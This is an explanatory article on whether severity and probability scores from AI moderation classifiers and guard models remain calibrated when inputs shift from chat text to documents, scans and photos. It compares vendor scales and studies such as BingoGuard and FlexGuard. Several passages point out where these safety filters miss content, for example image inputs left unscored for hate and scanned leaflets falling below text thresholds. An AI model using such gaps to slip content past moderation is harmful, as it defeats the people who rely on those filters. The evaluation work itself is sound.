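# Are severity scores from AI safety classifiers calibrated when inputs move from chat text to scanned documents and photos?

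## What does it mean for a harm score to be calibrated?

A moderation classifier is a model that reads a piece of content and returns scores or labels for categories of harm, such as hate, violence or self-harm. Online platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer AI systems run them on what users type and what the system answers, and a classifier built from a language model for this purpose is called a guard model. The number or level a classifier returns is a harm score. The company then needs a rule for acting on the score, usually a threshold at or above which it blocks the content or sends it to a person for review.

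Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen chat messages in its customer-service assistant. Its staff read 1,000 messages, judge 100 of them harmful, test several score thresholds and choose 0.8. At that threshold, the classifier misses 10 of the 100 harmful messages, a miss rate of 10%, and flags 18 of the 900 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The company finds these rates acceptable. Some months later, it starts allowing PDF uploads without changing the threshold.

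A PDF can hold several kinds of input at once. Some of its text is machine-readable, much like a very long chat message. Other pages may be scans, which a text classifier can't read until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the images into machine-readable text. Pages may also contain photos. So the company now has four channels (chat text, document text, scanned pages and photos) and a threshold that it tuned on chat text. Whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing on the other three depends on what it meant on chat text, which isn't obvious.

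### Probability and severity

A harm score can measure either the probability that content belongs to a harm category or the severity of the harm, on an ordered scale such as 0 to 7. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might well consider the second more severe. The two scores can also differ within a single answer. A sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters* has a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. A company that blocks content at a probability of 0.8 will therefore block a lot of unmistakable but mild rudeness and let through a veiled threat that scores 0.3.

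A guard model is built to write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how to derive a score by taking the raw values the model computes for the two words as its next output and converting them into two shares that sum to one. The result has the form of a probability, but nothing in the method makes it match how often such content is actually harmful. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests because the scores of those services "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

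A severity level needs a written scale to have meaning. In Microsoft's *Harm categories*, level 4 for hate covers insults and slurs against identity groups with intent to hurt, and level 5 covers dehumanisation. A level can be checked because human raters can apply descriptions like these.

### Two definitions of calibration

A harm score is calibrated when its intended meaning matches what people find when they check the scored items. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that the concept comes from meteorology. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%. Likewise, if a harm score is a probability, people should judge about 80% of the items that scored 0.8 to be harmful.

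A severity level of 4 needs a different test because it is not a frequency. When a classifier assigns items level 4, people who apply the same written scale should also rate them at about 4. The spread of their ratings matters as well as the average, because if they rated half of the items 1 and the other half 7, the average would be exactly 4 but the level would be useless.

Both definitions depend on human judgement, and people can disagree widely. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five trained annotators the same 1,000 tweets and the same one-sentence definition of toxicity. One annotator labelled 12 tweets toxic and another labelled 103. The researchers reasonably took the majority vote as the truth, but a score calibrated to the majority is badly calibrated to the strictest annotator. A company whose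 reviewers are stricter than the people who labelled the training data will see a mismatch even on chat text.

### Expected calibration error

To put a figure on the mismatch of a probability score, researchers sort items into groups with similar scores, called bins. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of items that turned out to be harmful. Then they average the gaps, with more weight on the larger bins. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

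ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|

Here N is the number of items, n_b the number in bin b, s_b the average score in that bin and h_b the share of its items that people judged harmful. Suppose 100 messages score 0.9 and another 100 score 0.1. People judge 70 messages in the first group harmful and 10 in the second.

| Bin | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
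| 100 messages at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 messages at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.10, which many papers would write as 10% or 10 points. All of the error comes from the first group, which the company blocks. With a score of 0.9, we would expect 10 of those hundred messages to be harmless, but 30 were. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind most current practice, also defines a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any one bin. It is 0.20 in this example, and is arguably the more useful number for a company with a threshold at 0.8.

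The ECE formula in Guo and colleagues compares the model's confidence in whichever label it predicts with how often that label is right. A message with a harm score of 0.1 therefore counts as a prediction of "harmless" with confidence 0.9. In the example, all 200 messages land in one bin with confidence 0.9, and 160 of the predictions are right, so the ECE is again 0.10. The two versions can differ, however. If the group scored 0.9 had 80 harmful messages and the group scored 0.1 had none, each group's harm score would be off by 0.1, and the ECE measured on harm scores would still be 0.10. Measured on confidence, the ECE would be zero, because 180 of the 200 predictions would be right, which matches the confidence of 0.9. The model would be overconfident when it predicts "harmful" and underconfident when it predicts "harmless", and the two errors would cancel. Liu and colleagues use the confidence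 version for guard models, so a low ECE in their results doesn't show that 80% of messages scored 0.8 are harmful.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE can depend on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. So differences of a point or two in ECE between classifiers probably don't deserve much attention.

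The same calculation would work for severity levels, with the average human rating in place of the share of harmful items. It would group items by level, take the gap between each level and its average human rating, and average those gaps, weighted by group size. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 6 to 7, which may not be true on an ordered scale.

### Ranking is a separate matter

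A classifier can rank items correctly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a classifier might score ten messages, two of them harmful, giving the harmful ones 0.95 and 0.90 and each of the eight harmless ones 0.70. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.8 makes no mistakes. But if the scores were calibrated probabilities, we would expect five or six of the eight messages scored 0.70 to be harmful, and none are. With the two harmful messages in one bin and the rest in another, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.575.

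Scores can also be perfectly calibrated without separating harmful messages from harmless ones. If each of the ten messages scores 0.2, the scores match the two-in-ten rate of harm but don't help find the two harmful messages. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, mention this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone.

Vidgen and colleagues found the first pattern in Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from the Google unit Jigsaw, when they tested it on tweets to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Its AUC was 0.899, which means a randomly chosen toxic tweet would outscore a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90% of the time. But tweets with a score near 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic, so adding up the raw scores would have greatly overestimated how much abuse a candidate received.

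Ranking and calibration are separate, so one can be improved without changing the other. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, rescaled the scores of six general-purpose language models with one fitted constant per model (temperature scaling). This cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and left the order of the items unchanged.

As long as only chat messages come in, the company in the example hardly needs calibration. It chose the 0.8 threshold by trial on labelled messages, so the scores only need to rank messages well. What 0.8 means starts to matter when the company applies the same threshold to PDFs without labelling any. Suppose harmless passages in PDFs score around 0.85 and harmful ones around 0.97. The classifier still ranks the harmful passages higher, but the old threshold flags all of them, including the harmless ones. The same problem can arise within chat. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which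 studies detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules), points out that a threshold chosen on a curated set of harmless prompts may give a very different false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is any difference between the data used to train or tune a classifier and the data it now receives. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, because nearly every author used a different term for such shifts. In their definitions, x is the input (here, the content) and y is the correct label.

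In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(y|x), does not. For example, chat messages are short and informal, while PDFs hold contracts, medical letters and theses. This shift can break calibration unless the score is exactly right for every kind of passage, because calibration only requires the right average over everything that receives a given score. Suppose 100 chat messages score 0.8. Of these, 80 are short, and 72 of the short ones are harmful; the other 20 are long and formal, and 8 of those are harmful. In total, 80 of the 100 are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose 100 PDF passages also score 0.8, but 20 are short and 80 are long. At the same rates, 18 of the short ones and 32 of the long ones are harmful, so a score of 0.8 now corresponds to a 50% chance of harm, even though neither the classifier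 nor the policy has changed.

Prior probability shift is a change in how common harm is, P(y), while what harmful and harmless items look like, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, customers may upload mostly invoices and claim forms, with one harmful passage in 100 where chat had one in 10. The classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate don't change, so out of 1,000 passages it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of those 29 flagged passages are harmful, compared with 90 of 108 flagged messages on chat. The scores are also too high. On chat, a score of 0.8 meant 4:1 odds of harm. The overall odds of harm have fallen by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the same score now means odds of 4:11, or a probability of about 27%. This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because anyone who knows the new rate of harm can adjust the scores with the same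 arithmetic. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that such a correction restores precision (the share of accepted decisions that are right), but the system then decides fewer items automatically.

The remaining kind is concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes, so P(y|x) changes while P(x) does not. A slur in a chat message is usually abuse, but a court record can contain the same slur as evidence, because a clerk wrote down what a witness heard. Level 4 on Microsoft's hate scale depends on an intention to hurt. The clerk has no such intention, so a rater who saw the whole record would probably assign a lower level.

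The difficulty of this case depends on how much of the document the classifier receives. If the company's software splits the PDF into paragraphs and submits them one at a time, the paragraph with the slur may be identical to a chat message, and no classifier could rate both correctly. If the software submits the whole record, the surrounding pages become part of x, and the problem becomes one of unfamiliar inputs, which a better classifier could in principle learn to handle. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three. *Available Guardrails* gives the practical reason: when the inputs look the same as before, they contain no signal for correcting the scores, so someone has to label new examples.

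The arithmetic above is for probability scores, but a set of items scored at severity level 4 is also a mixture, and its average human rating can drift for the same reasons.

Uploaded PDFs will probably bring all of these shifts at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set aside the case in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change, partly because it is rarer and partly because such shifts are "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Methods have improved since then, but calibration on one dataset still guarantees nothing about another. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) showed this experimentally with classifiers for images, text and online advertisements. Moreo treats it as almost true by definition, since calibration is a property of a classifier together with a particular distribution of data. The newest evidence for guard models comes from *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues,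 2026), which found that every public guard model tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one input format that was new to it. Those formats were records of AI agents at work and content to judge against a custom policy. All of it was machine-readable text, and the scores were probabilities, so extending the result to scans, photos and severity levels is an inference, though a modest one.

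## What do the published scales promise for text, images and mixed content?

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all publish definitions of their harm scores, but the definitions differ. Microsoft's levels measure severity, OpenAI's scores measure probability, and Google returns a separate score for each. Amazon has several definitions, and its newest score doesn't exactly measure either severity or probability.

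The published scales cover text and images, but none covers whole documents. The company's software therefore has to split a PDF into passages and images, and each piece gets a score on the scale for its type. A scanned page can be submitted as an image or, after OCR, as text, so what the score means depends partly on which format the company chooses.

### Severity levels on three scales

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives each item a level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The level indicates how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Text and images submitted with text get a level from 0 to 7. An image on its own gets only 0, 2, 4 or 6, labeled Safe, Low, Medium and High. Customers can request the same four values for text, and the service then rounds odd levels down, so a 5 becomes a 4.

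The coarser image scale matters if a company sets its threshold at an odd-numbered level. Suppose it blocks text at level 5 or above, to stop dehumanising language but allow plain insults. On images, only a 6 would reach that threshold. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would give a 4 to a picture that belonged at 5 on the full scale, and the picture would pass. If human raters used the full scale, that score would also count as a calibration error of one level.

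An even threshold solves the rounding problem. The written definitions are harder to deal with. For hate, they run roughly as follows:

| Label | Text | Image alone | Image with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2: support for an identity group; 3: prejudice and stereotypes | Support for a group, or bias against it | Support for a group, stereotypes, discrimination |
| Medium | 4: insults and slurs meant to hurt; 5: dehumanisation, denial of events | Promotion of action against a group, sentiments of superiority | Insults, bullying, dehumanisation |
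| High | 6: appeals to act against a group; 7: intent to commit hate crimes | Hate speech that leads to more hate speech or to hate crimes | Threats, calls for violence, extremist recruitment |

Microsoft's service can return eight severity levels for an image with text, but Microsoft describes only four, so the documentation doesn't explain how a 4 differs from a 5. In an early preview, Microsoft limited this scale to 0, 2, 4 and 6, which may be why there are still only four descriptions.

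The three scales agree fairly well at Low. Oddly, support for an identity group counts as Low rather than Safe on all three. One of Microsoft's examples of a Low image is a representation of the "No Hate Speech" movement. On the text scale, the description of level 2 is about positive characterisation of identity groups, but the example is "I hate you," so a human rater applying that level would have to choose between the two.

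The scales differ at Medium and High. Suppose a PDF contains a leaflet that urges readers to shun a religious group. As text, it is level 6 because it appeals for action against people based on their identity. As an image, it is Medium, or level 4, because Microsoft's example of a Medium image is one that promotes social avoidance of an identity group. A company could also submit the scan as an image with text, using Microsoft's OCR option, but the leaflet would probably still be Medium because High mostly requires threats, calls for violence or recruitment. A company that blocks at level 6 would therefore stop the typed leaflet and let the scanned one through, even if every classifier followed its definitions perfectly.

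Microsoft's guide to Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, gives longer lists for the same four labels. Text that claims superiority to justify discrimination is High, while an image that expresses superiority is Medium. But the image scale can also be stricter, since its High list includes "racism" without conditions, whereas a racist remark in text could be anything from Low (a stereotype) to High (praise for genocide). So no fixed correction, such as adding 2 to every image level, would line the scales up.

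The Foundry lists also apply to documents. For hate, a slur in a research paper, a dictionary or a direct quotation in the media is Low. By analogy, a court record that quotes a slur should probably get a 2, while the same slur in an abusive chat message would get a 4. For violence, historical references to genocide are Medium even when the writer doesn't endorse it. The safe contexts for hate include history, so a textbook chapter on the Holocaust could be Safe for hate but Medium for violence. The Medium score would be correct by Microsoft's definition, but a company that tuned its threshold on customer-service chats may never have seen such a case.

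### Scores that stand for probability

Google's filters for its Gemini models return a probability score and a severity score, each between 0 and 1, for every harm category. In a sample response, Google labels a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content as High and a severity of 0.43 as Medium. How a filter uses the two scores depends on where the customer configures it.

The default method in Google's cloud API is called SEVERITY, but it blocks an answer when either the probability score or the severity score reaches the chosen level. The alternative, PROBABILITY, ignores the severity score. The threshold menu in the cloud console offers only probability, and Google's separate Gemini API for developers also blocks on probability alone. If the customer chooses to block only High, all of these would block the sample answer because its probability score is 0.95. Only the SEVERITY method would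 block a veiled threat with a low probability and a High severity.

None of the settings blocks content based on severity alone. To allow mild rudeness but stop severe content, a customer would have to turn off automatic blocking and write a rule that uses the two scores. Google doesn't make the setting that turns off automatic blocking available to everyone.

The same label also covers different values on the two scales. In another of Google's examples, an answer has a probability of 0.72 for harassment and a severity of 0.31, and both are labeled Medium. Google briefly defines each harm category but doesn't describe what a severity of 0.3 or 0.4 looks like, so human raters have no written scale for checking the severity score, unlike with Microsoft's levels. Both scores describe the model's response, so a low score on an answer about an uploaded page doesn't mean the page is harmless.

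OpenAI makes the most explicit claim about calibration. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it announced a free classifier for text and images whose scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates its policies. A version of the announcement on its developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, described the scores as "designed to represent the probability" of a violation. In its current developer guide, OpenAI defines a score a little more cautiously, as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category.

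Neither wording refers to severity. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or physical injury, so the high score is correct even if the film is suitable for families.

Only six of the model's 13 categories cover images: violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm content. The other seven, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, cover only text. If a company submits an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 for all seven because it didn't check the image for those harms. A scan of a racist pamphlet would get 0 for hate if the company submitted it as a picture, while the same words could score 0.9 after OCR. The response includes a field that lists which input types each score applies to, so the company's software can recognise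 these zeros if it checks that field.

The published evidence doesn't settle whether the scores are calibrated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for every category, but only for text and only as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank items, so these results can't confirm the claim about probability. OpenAI's announcement, guide and developer information give no calibration figures by input type.

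Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also has two products whose scores represent probability. One is Bedrock Guardrails, which screens the inputs and outputs of AI models. Its content filters sort each item into None, Low, Medium or High confidence. According to *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, High confidence for hate means a high likelihood that the statement is hateful. The filters also accept images. *Block harmful images with content filters* extends the definition of hate to include the symbols of hate groups, and the definition of insults to include offensive hand gestures.

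The other product, Rekognition, analyses images and videos and returns a confidence from 0 to 100. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* defines this number as the probability that a prediction is correct, but does so in an answer about ordinary labels such as "Water" and "Palm Tree". For harmful content, AWS's *ModerationLabel* defines it similarly, as the confidence that Rekognition has identified the label correctly, but doesn't mention probability. Each moderation label also has a level from 1 to 3, which gives its place in a hierarchy rather than its severity. For example, "Graphic Male Nudity" sits below "Explicit Nudity".

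### A severity score that measures fit

In June 2026, AWS launched an API that runs individual Bedrock checks and returns numeric scores (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). For harmful content, it returns a "severity score" of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In *Score definitions*, AWS defines this score as how strongly the content matches the category's criteria, not how certain the model is.

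Strength of match is also not quite the same as severity of harm. "You're an idiot" fits a definition of insults almost perfectly but does little damage. A coded threat might fit the definition of violence poorly and be far more serious. AWS nevertheless states in its technical reference for the same score, *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry*, that higher values indicate "greater severity". A customer who reads only that reference, and not the fuller definition, will probably take 0.8 for a measure of harm.

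For now, this score exists only for text. AWS mentions in *Concepts* that the message format could carry images or documents in future.

### Four assumptions about the number

A deployer might assume that a severity score is a probability, that a higher score means worse harm, that the same score means the same thing for text, images and mixed content, and that a threshold tuned on chat also works for scanned documents and photos. The table shows which of these assumptions each vendor's documentation supports.

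| Score | Probability? | Higher is worse? | Same in every channel? | Chat threshold carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure levels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google, probability score | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, severity score | No | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, moderation scores | Yes | Not stated | Implied for six categories, no for seven | Not stated |
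| AWS, Bedrock filters | Yes, in four steps | Not stated | Implied for text and images | Implied for text and images |
| AWS, Bedrock severity score | No | Documents differ | Text only | Text only |
| AWS, Rekognition | Yes | Not stated | No text scale | No text scale |

In practice, a probability score might tend to rise with severity, which would support the second assumption. No vendor's definition guarantees this, so it has to be measured.

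AWS makes the strongest claim on the third assumption. When it introduced Bedrock's image filters, it promised "consistent protection across modalities". But its guide to the filters doesn't give miss rates or false-alarm rates for the two input types, so a customer can't tell from the guide how consistent the protection is. OpenAI's claim similarly implies that, in the six categories that cover images, a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability of a violation for both text and images. That is true only if the scores are calibrated on each input type separately.

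Microsoft doesn't treat one severity threshold as right for both text and image models. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists a default threshold of Medium for filters on text models and Low for filters on image models. If the classifiers follow their definitions, the text default lets a written stereotype through, while the image default blocks a poster against hate speech. Microsoft may have good reasons for being stricter with image models.

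Image filtering in AWS's Bedrock is off until the customer turns it on, and text and images then share one filter strength in each category. A company that tuned the strength on chat and later turns on image filtering therefore applies its chat threshold to images without deciding to. Amazon Rekognition leaves out moderation labels with a confidence below 50 unless the customer chooses another minimum. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so there is usually no default threshold to carry over.

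Setting names can also mislead a company that changes vendors. In Bedrock, a filter strength of High blocks everything with Low confidence or above, while in Foundry, a threshold of High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft labels the Foundry setting "most restrictive", although by its own description that setting flags the least content.

OpenAI's promise about thresholds covers new versions of its model, not new kinds of input. In the forum post, OpenAI told developers that thresholds set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones. In the current guide, it warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. One developer replied to the post with scores from the old and new models. Harassment had risen from 0.46 to 0.89, and graphic violence had fallen from 0.46 to 0.18. This doesn't test the promise, which applies only from the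 calibrated model onwards, but it does show how much the effect of a fixed threshold can change between models. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught both harms on the old model and only harassment on the new one.

Microsoft and AWS both advise customers to test on their own data. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety states that no single estimate of accuracy applies to every use, that results are more accurate on shorter text, and that the service may miss harm in unclear or edited images. When a company starts accepting scanned documents, much of what it receives is long passages and unclear images. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 rows of text or 50 images per category, which is enough to reveal a large failure but not to set a threshold with much confidence. If the classifier missed 5 of 50 harmful images, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about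 4% to 21%.

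## Does a higher score mean worse harm?

Vendors that define their scores as probabilities don't promise that a higher score means worse harm, and the usual way of training a guard model gives little reason to expect it. Developers show the model messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and adjust it to reduce a penalty. For a message labelled unsafe, the penalty is typically −log p, where p is the model's score for "unsafe". If a rude remark and a bomb recipe are both labelled unsafe, each adds a penalty of about 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so the training doesn't push the recipe's score above the remark's.

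Training pulls the score p towards the share q of similar messages labelled "unsafe", because the average penalty, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is lowest when p = q. Suppose 99 of 100 labellers would call a crude insult unsafe, but only 50 would say the same of a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, because it could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. An ideally trained model gives the insult 0.99 and the question 0.50, since the score reflects how many people would call the message unsafe, not how much harm it could do. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets Perspective's toxicity scores similarly, with a score of 0.8 meaning that about 80% of users would call the text toxic.

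Such a score could still rise with severity over part of its range. Mild content is often borderline, so labellers disagree about it and it gets middling scores. They mostly agree that worse content is harmful, so it scores higher. But once nearly everyone agrees, the score is close to 1 and can't distinguish bad content from terrible content.

### Scores at four levels of harm

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers from AI systems. The researchers wrote severity scales for 11 topics, with level 0 for safe answers and levels 1 to 4 for increasingly harmful ones. The level depends partly on whether an answer discusses, explains or endorses a harmful act, how many people it could hurt and how graphic it is. On privacy, for example, a level 1 answer explains the dangers of data leaks, a level 2 answer describes methods of intrusion in general terms, and a level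 3 answer gives detailed instructions. Level 4 covers material that could harm whole groups, such as a workable plan for accessing government secrets.

The test set has 988 AI-written answers with expert-labelled levels. The table shows the percentage of answers at each level that each of four models flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 (from Meta) and WildGuard are guard models trained on safe/unsafe labels, GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model, and BingoGuard is the guard model that Yin and colleagues trained.

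| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The rates climb steeply up to level 3 and then flatten. The small dips at level 4 could be chance, since each level has at most a few hundred answers. The low rates at level 1 aren't necessarily failures, because that level includes official statistics and educational material, which many policies allow. It is more worrying that Llama Guard 3 classified about a quarter of the level 4 answers, the worst ones, as safe, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the harm is mild.

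High scores are hardly more informative. Yin and colleagues averaged the probability of "unsafe" at each severity level for two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, and neither model's averages rose steadily with severity. Llama Guard 3's average was above 0.9 at every level. Its level 1 average can't cover all the level 1 answers, because the model flagged only 10.2% of them. If the rest scored below 0.5, the average over all of them would be at most about 0.55. Presumably the averages cover only the answers that each model flagged. If so, answers flagged by Llama Guard 3 tend to score above 0.9 whether they belong at level 1 or level 4.

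The test set also has 279 queries with more than one answer, so a classifier's ranking of the answers can be compared with their ranking by severity. Llama Guard 3's ranking by probability contradicted the severity ranking on 56 of these queries (20%). Agreement on the other 80% is clearly better than chance and might be enough for roughly sorting a review queue. MD-Judge's ranking was wrong on 70 queries and BingoGuard's on 80. BingoGuard's result is odd because its training included severity levels and its average probability followed the levels more closely than the others' did. Evidently a model can learn about severity without its "unsafe" probability becoming a good measure of it.

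Research on online comments gives a similar figure. In a competition run by Jigsaw, raters looked at pairs of toxic comments and chose the more harmful one. The best single model in *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022) matched about 80% of these choices. The researchers read 100 of its worst mismatches and attributed 68 to errors by the human raters, 3 to errors by the model and 29 to ties. They were judging their own model, but some of the choices were clearly hard to call. They trained the model on yes/no labels for several kinds of toxicity, which they converted into points: 12 for "severe toxic", 8 for a threat and 4 for plain "toxic". This put a severity scale into the training data by hand, so the result doesn't show that safe/unsafe labels are enough to teach a model severity.

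### Training on severity itself

BingoGuard can also give a severity level as a separate answer, which works much better than inferring severity from its probability. It achieved a macro-F1 of 78.4 out of 100 for severity levels, while GPT-4o scored 54.3 with five examples in its prompt and 44.2 with none. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all levels equally, and the F1 for a level is high only if the model finds most of the items at that level and rarely assigns that level to other items.

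Some of this lead probably comes from BingoGuard's training data, which was generated by models that had learned to imitate answers from the same pool as the test set. Macro-F1 also treats all errors alike, so rating a level 4 answer as level 1 lowers the score no more than rating it as level 3. For a company with a threshold at level 3, only the first error would put the answer below the threshold.

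*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, which kept the same base model and changed what it learned from. The test set sorts prompts and answers into five tiers, from benign to extreme, and applies three policies. The strict policy forbids everything above benign, the moderate one also allows the low tier, and the loose one forbids only the top two tiers. If a probability score tracked severity, a company could switch from the strict policy to the loose one by raising its threshold. To give each model the best chance of adapting this way, Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy on held-out examples.

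The model's average F1 on prompts across the three policies was 64.3 after training on safe/unsafe labels alone. Training on severity scores from 0 to 100 raised it to 77.9, and further training that rewarded accurate scores raised it to 81.8. Results on answers were similar. The finer scale alone didn't help. The researchers tested this by replacing each safe/unsafe label with a random number, usually low for safe items and high for unsafe ones, which didn't distinguish mild harm from severe. The average was 64.6, no real improvement, and the result on the model's worst policy fell from 59.5 to 51.9.

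Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.7 under the strict policy, exactly what a model that flagged every prompt would get, since half of the test prompts were benign. Under the moderate policy it scored 54.0, and flagging everything would have scored 54.5. No threshold on its probability seems to have done much better than flagging everything.

BingoGuard's severity levels did better, but its F1 fell from 81.8 under the strict policy to 68.3 under the loose one. Part of this drop is expected, because F1 tends to fall when fewer items count as harmful. But the F1 of FlexGuard, the model that Ding and colleagues trained, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. FlexGuard was trained on scales like the ones in the test, while BingoGuard was trained on different ones, so severity training on one written scale may not transfer well to another. The comparison may also favour FlexGuard because a language model assigned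 the severity scores in its training data, and human annotators built the test set by correcting labels that a language model had proposed.

Developers sometimes use "severity" to mean something other than the degree of harm. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists three severity levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" means that the harm depends on context or that content might be classified differently in different applications. To find examples, the team trained a strict model and a loose one and applied the label wherever their results conflicted. The middle level therefore marks closeness to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a trivial joke and a serious threat could both be labeled controversial if each is open to dispute.

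### OpenAI's self-harm scores on a clinical scale

A deployer might still hope to get severity levels out of a commercial probability score by cutting it into bands. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tried this with OpenAI's moderation scores for self-harm. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist assigned each post to one of four levels based on a standard clinical scale:

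- Indicator: the post mentions suicide without any sign that the writer is at risk, for example out of worry about a friend.
- Ideation: the writer expresses hopelessness or a wish not to exist, but has no plan.
- Behaviour: the writer is considering a method or has access to means.
- Attempt: the post describes a past or imminent attempt.

The appropriate responses range from listing sources of help to calling emergency services. The researchers took the higher of OpenAI's self-harm and self-harm intent scores and divided the range into four bands, with cutoffs at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. They also tried a weighted mix of OpenAI's three self-harm scores.

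The median score rose with each level, so on average a higher score meant a more serious post. But the ranges overlapped a lot, especially between ideation and behaviour, and no fixed set of cut-offs separated neighbouring levels cleanly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the macro-F1 was 0.377 for the simple bands and 0.395 for the weighted mix. The weighted mix placed 69 of the 123 behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts in the attempt band, so a platform that relied on it would send emergency responses to many people who needed a conversation instead.

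The best alternative was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic, with the psychiatrist's definitions in its instructions. Its macro-F1 of 0.562 was better but still not good. Two simple classifiers trained on word frequencies in the posts scored about the same as OpenAI's service.

OpenAI's scores did better on a coarser task, separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. The weighted mix had an F1 of 0.860, slightly above Claude Haiku's 0.836. However, 335 of the 516 posts belonged to the upper levels, so putting every post there would have given an F1 of 0.787.

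On a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, the F1 for the same task fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, while the language models with clinical instructions scored between 0.84 and 0.93. Putting every sentence in the upper half would have scored 0.50. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to milder sentences that scored too high, but that alone couldn't lower the F1 below 0.50, so some serious sentences must also have scored too low. They don't mention choosing new cut-offs for the sentences. If they kept the old ones, the change from long posts to short sentences was enough to make those cut-offs unreliable, even though both are plain text.

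The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, rated the posts and wrote the models' instructions, so some of Claude Haiku's lead may come from following one clinician's wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs by eye, and a systematic search might have found better ones.

The clinical levels also differ from moderation severity levels because they measure the danger to the writer, while a scale like Microsoft's measures the consequences of showing the content to others. A calm farewell note may be mild to read and still indicate an emergency. OpenAI doesn't claim its scores measure either kind of severity, so the study is evidence against using the scores to measure severity rather than against the product.

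### How firm is the human standard?

All of these tests treat human ratings as the truth, so it matters how well the raters agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The ordinal version counts a gap of three levels as a larger disagreement than a gap of one. Yin and colleagues had six annotators rate a sample of 200 answers, with at least three ratings per answer, and found an ordinal alpha of 0.67, which means the annotators disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance.

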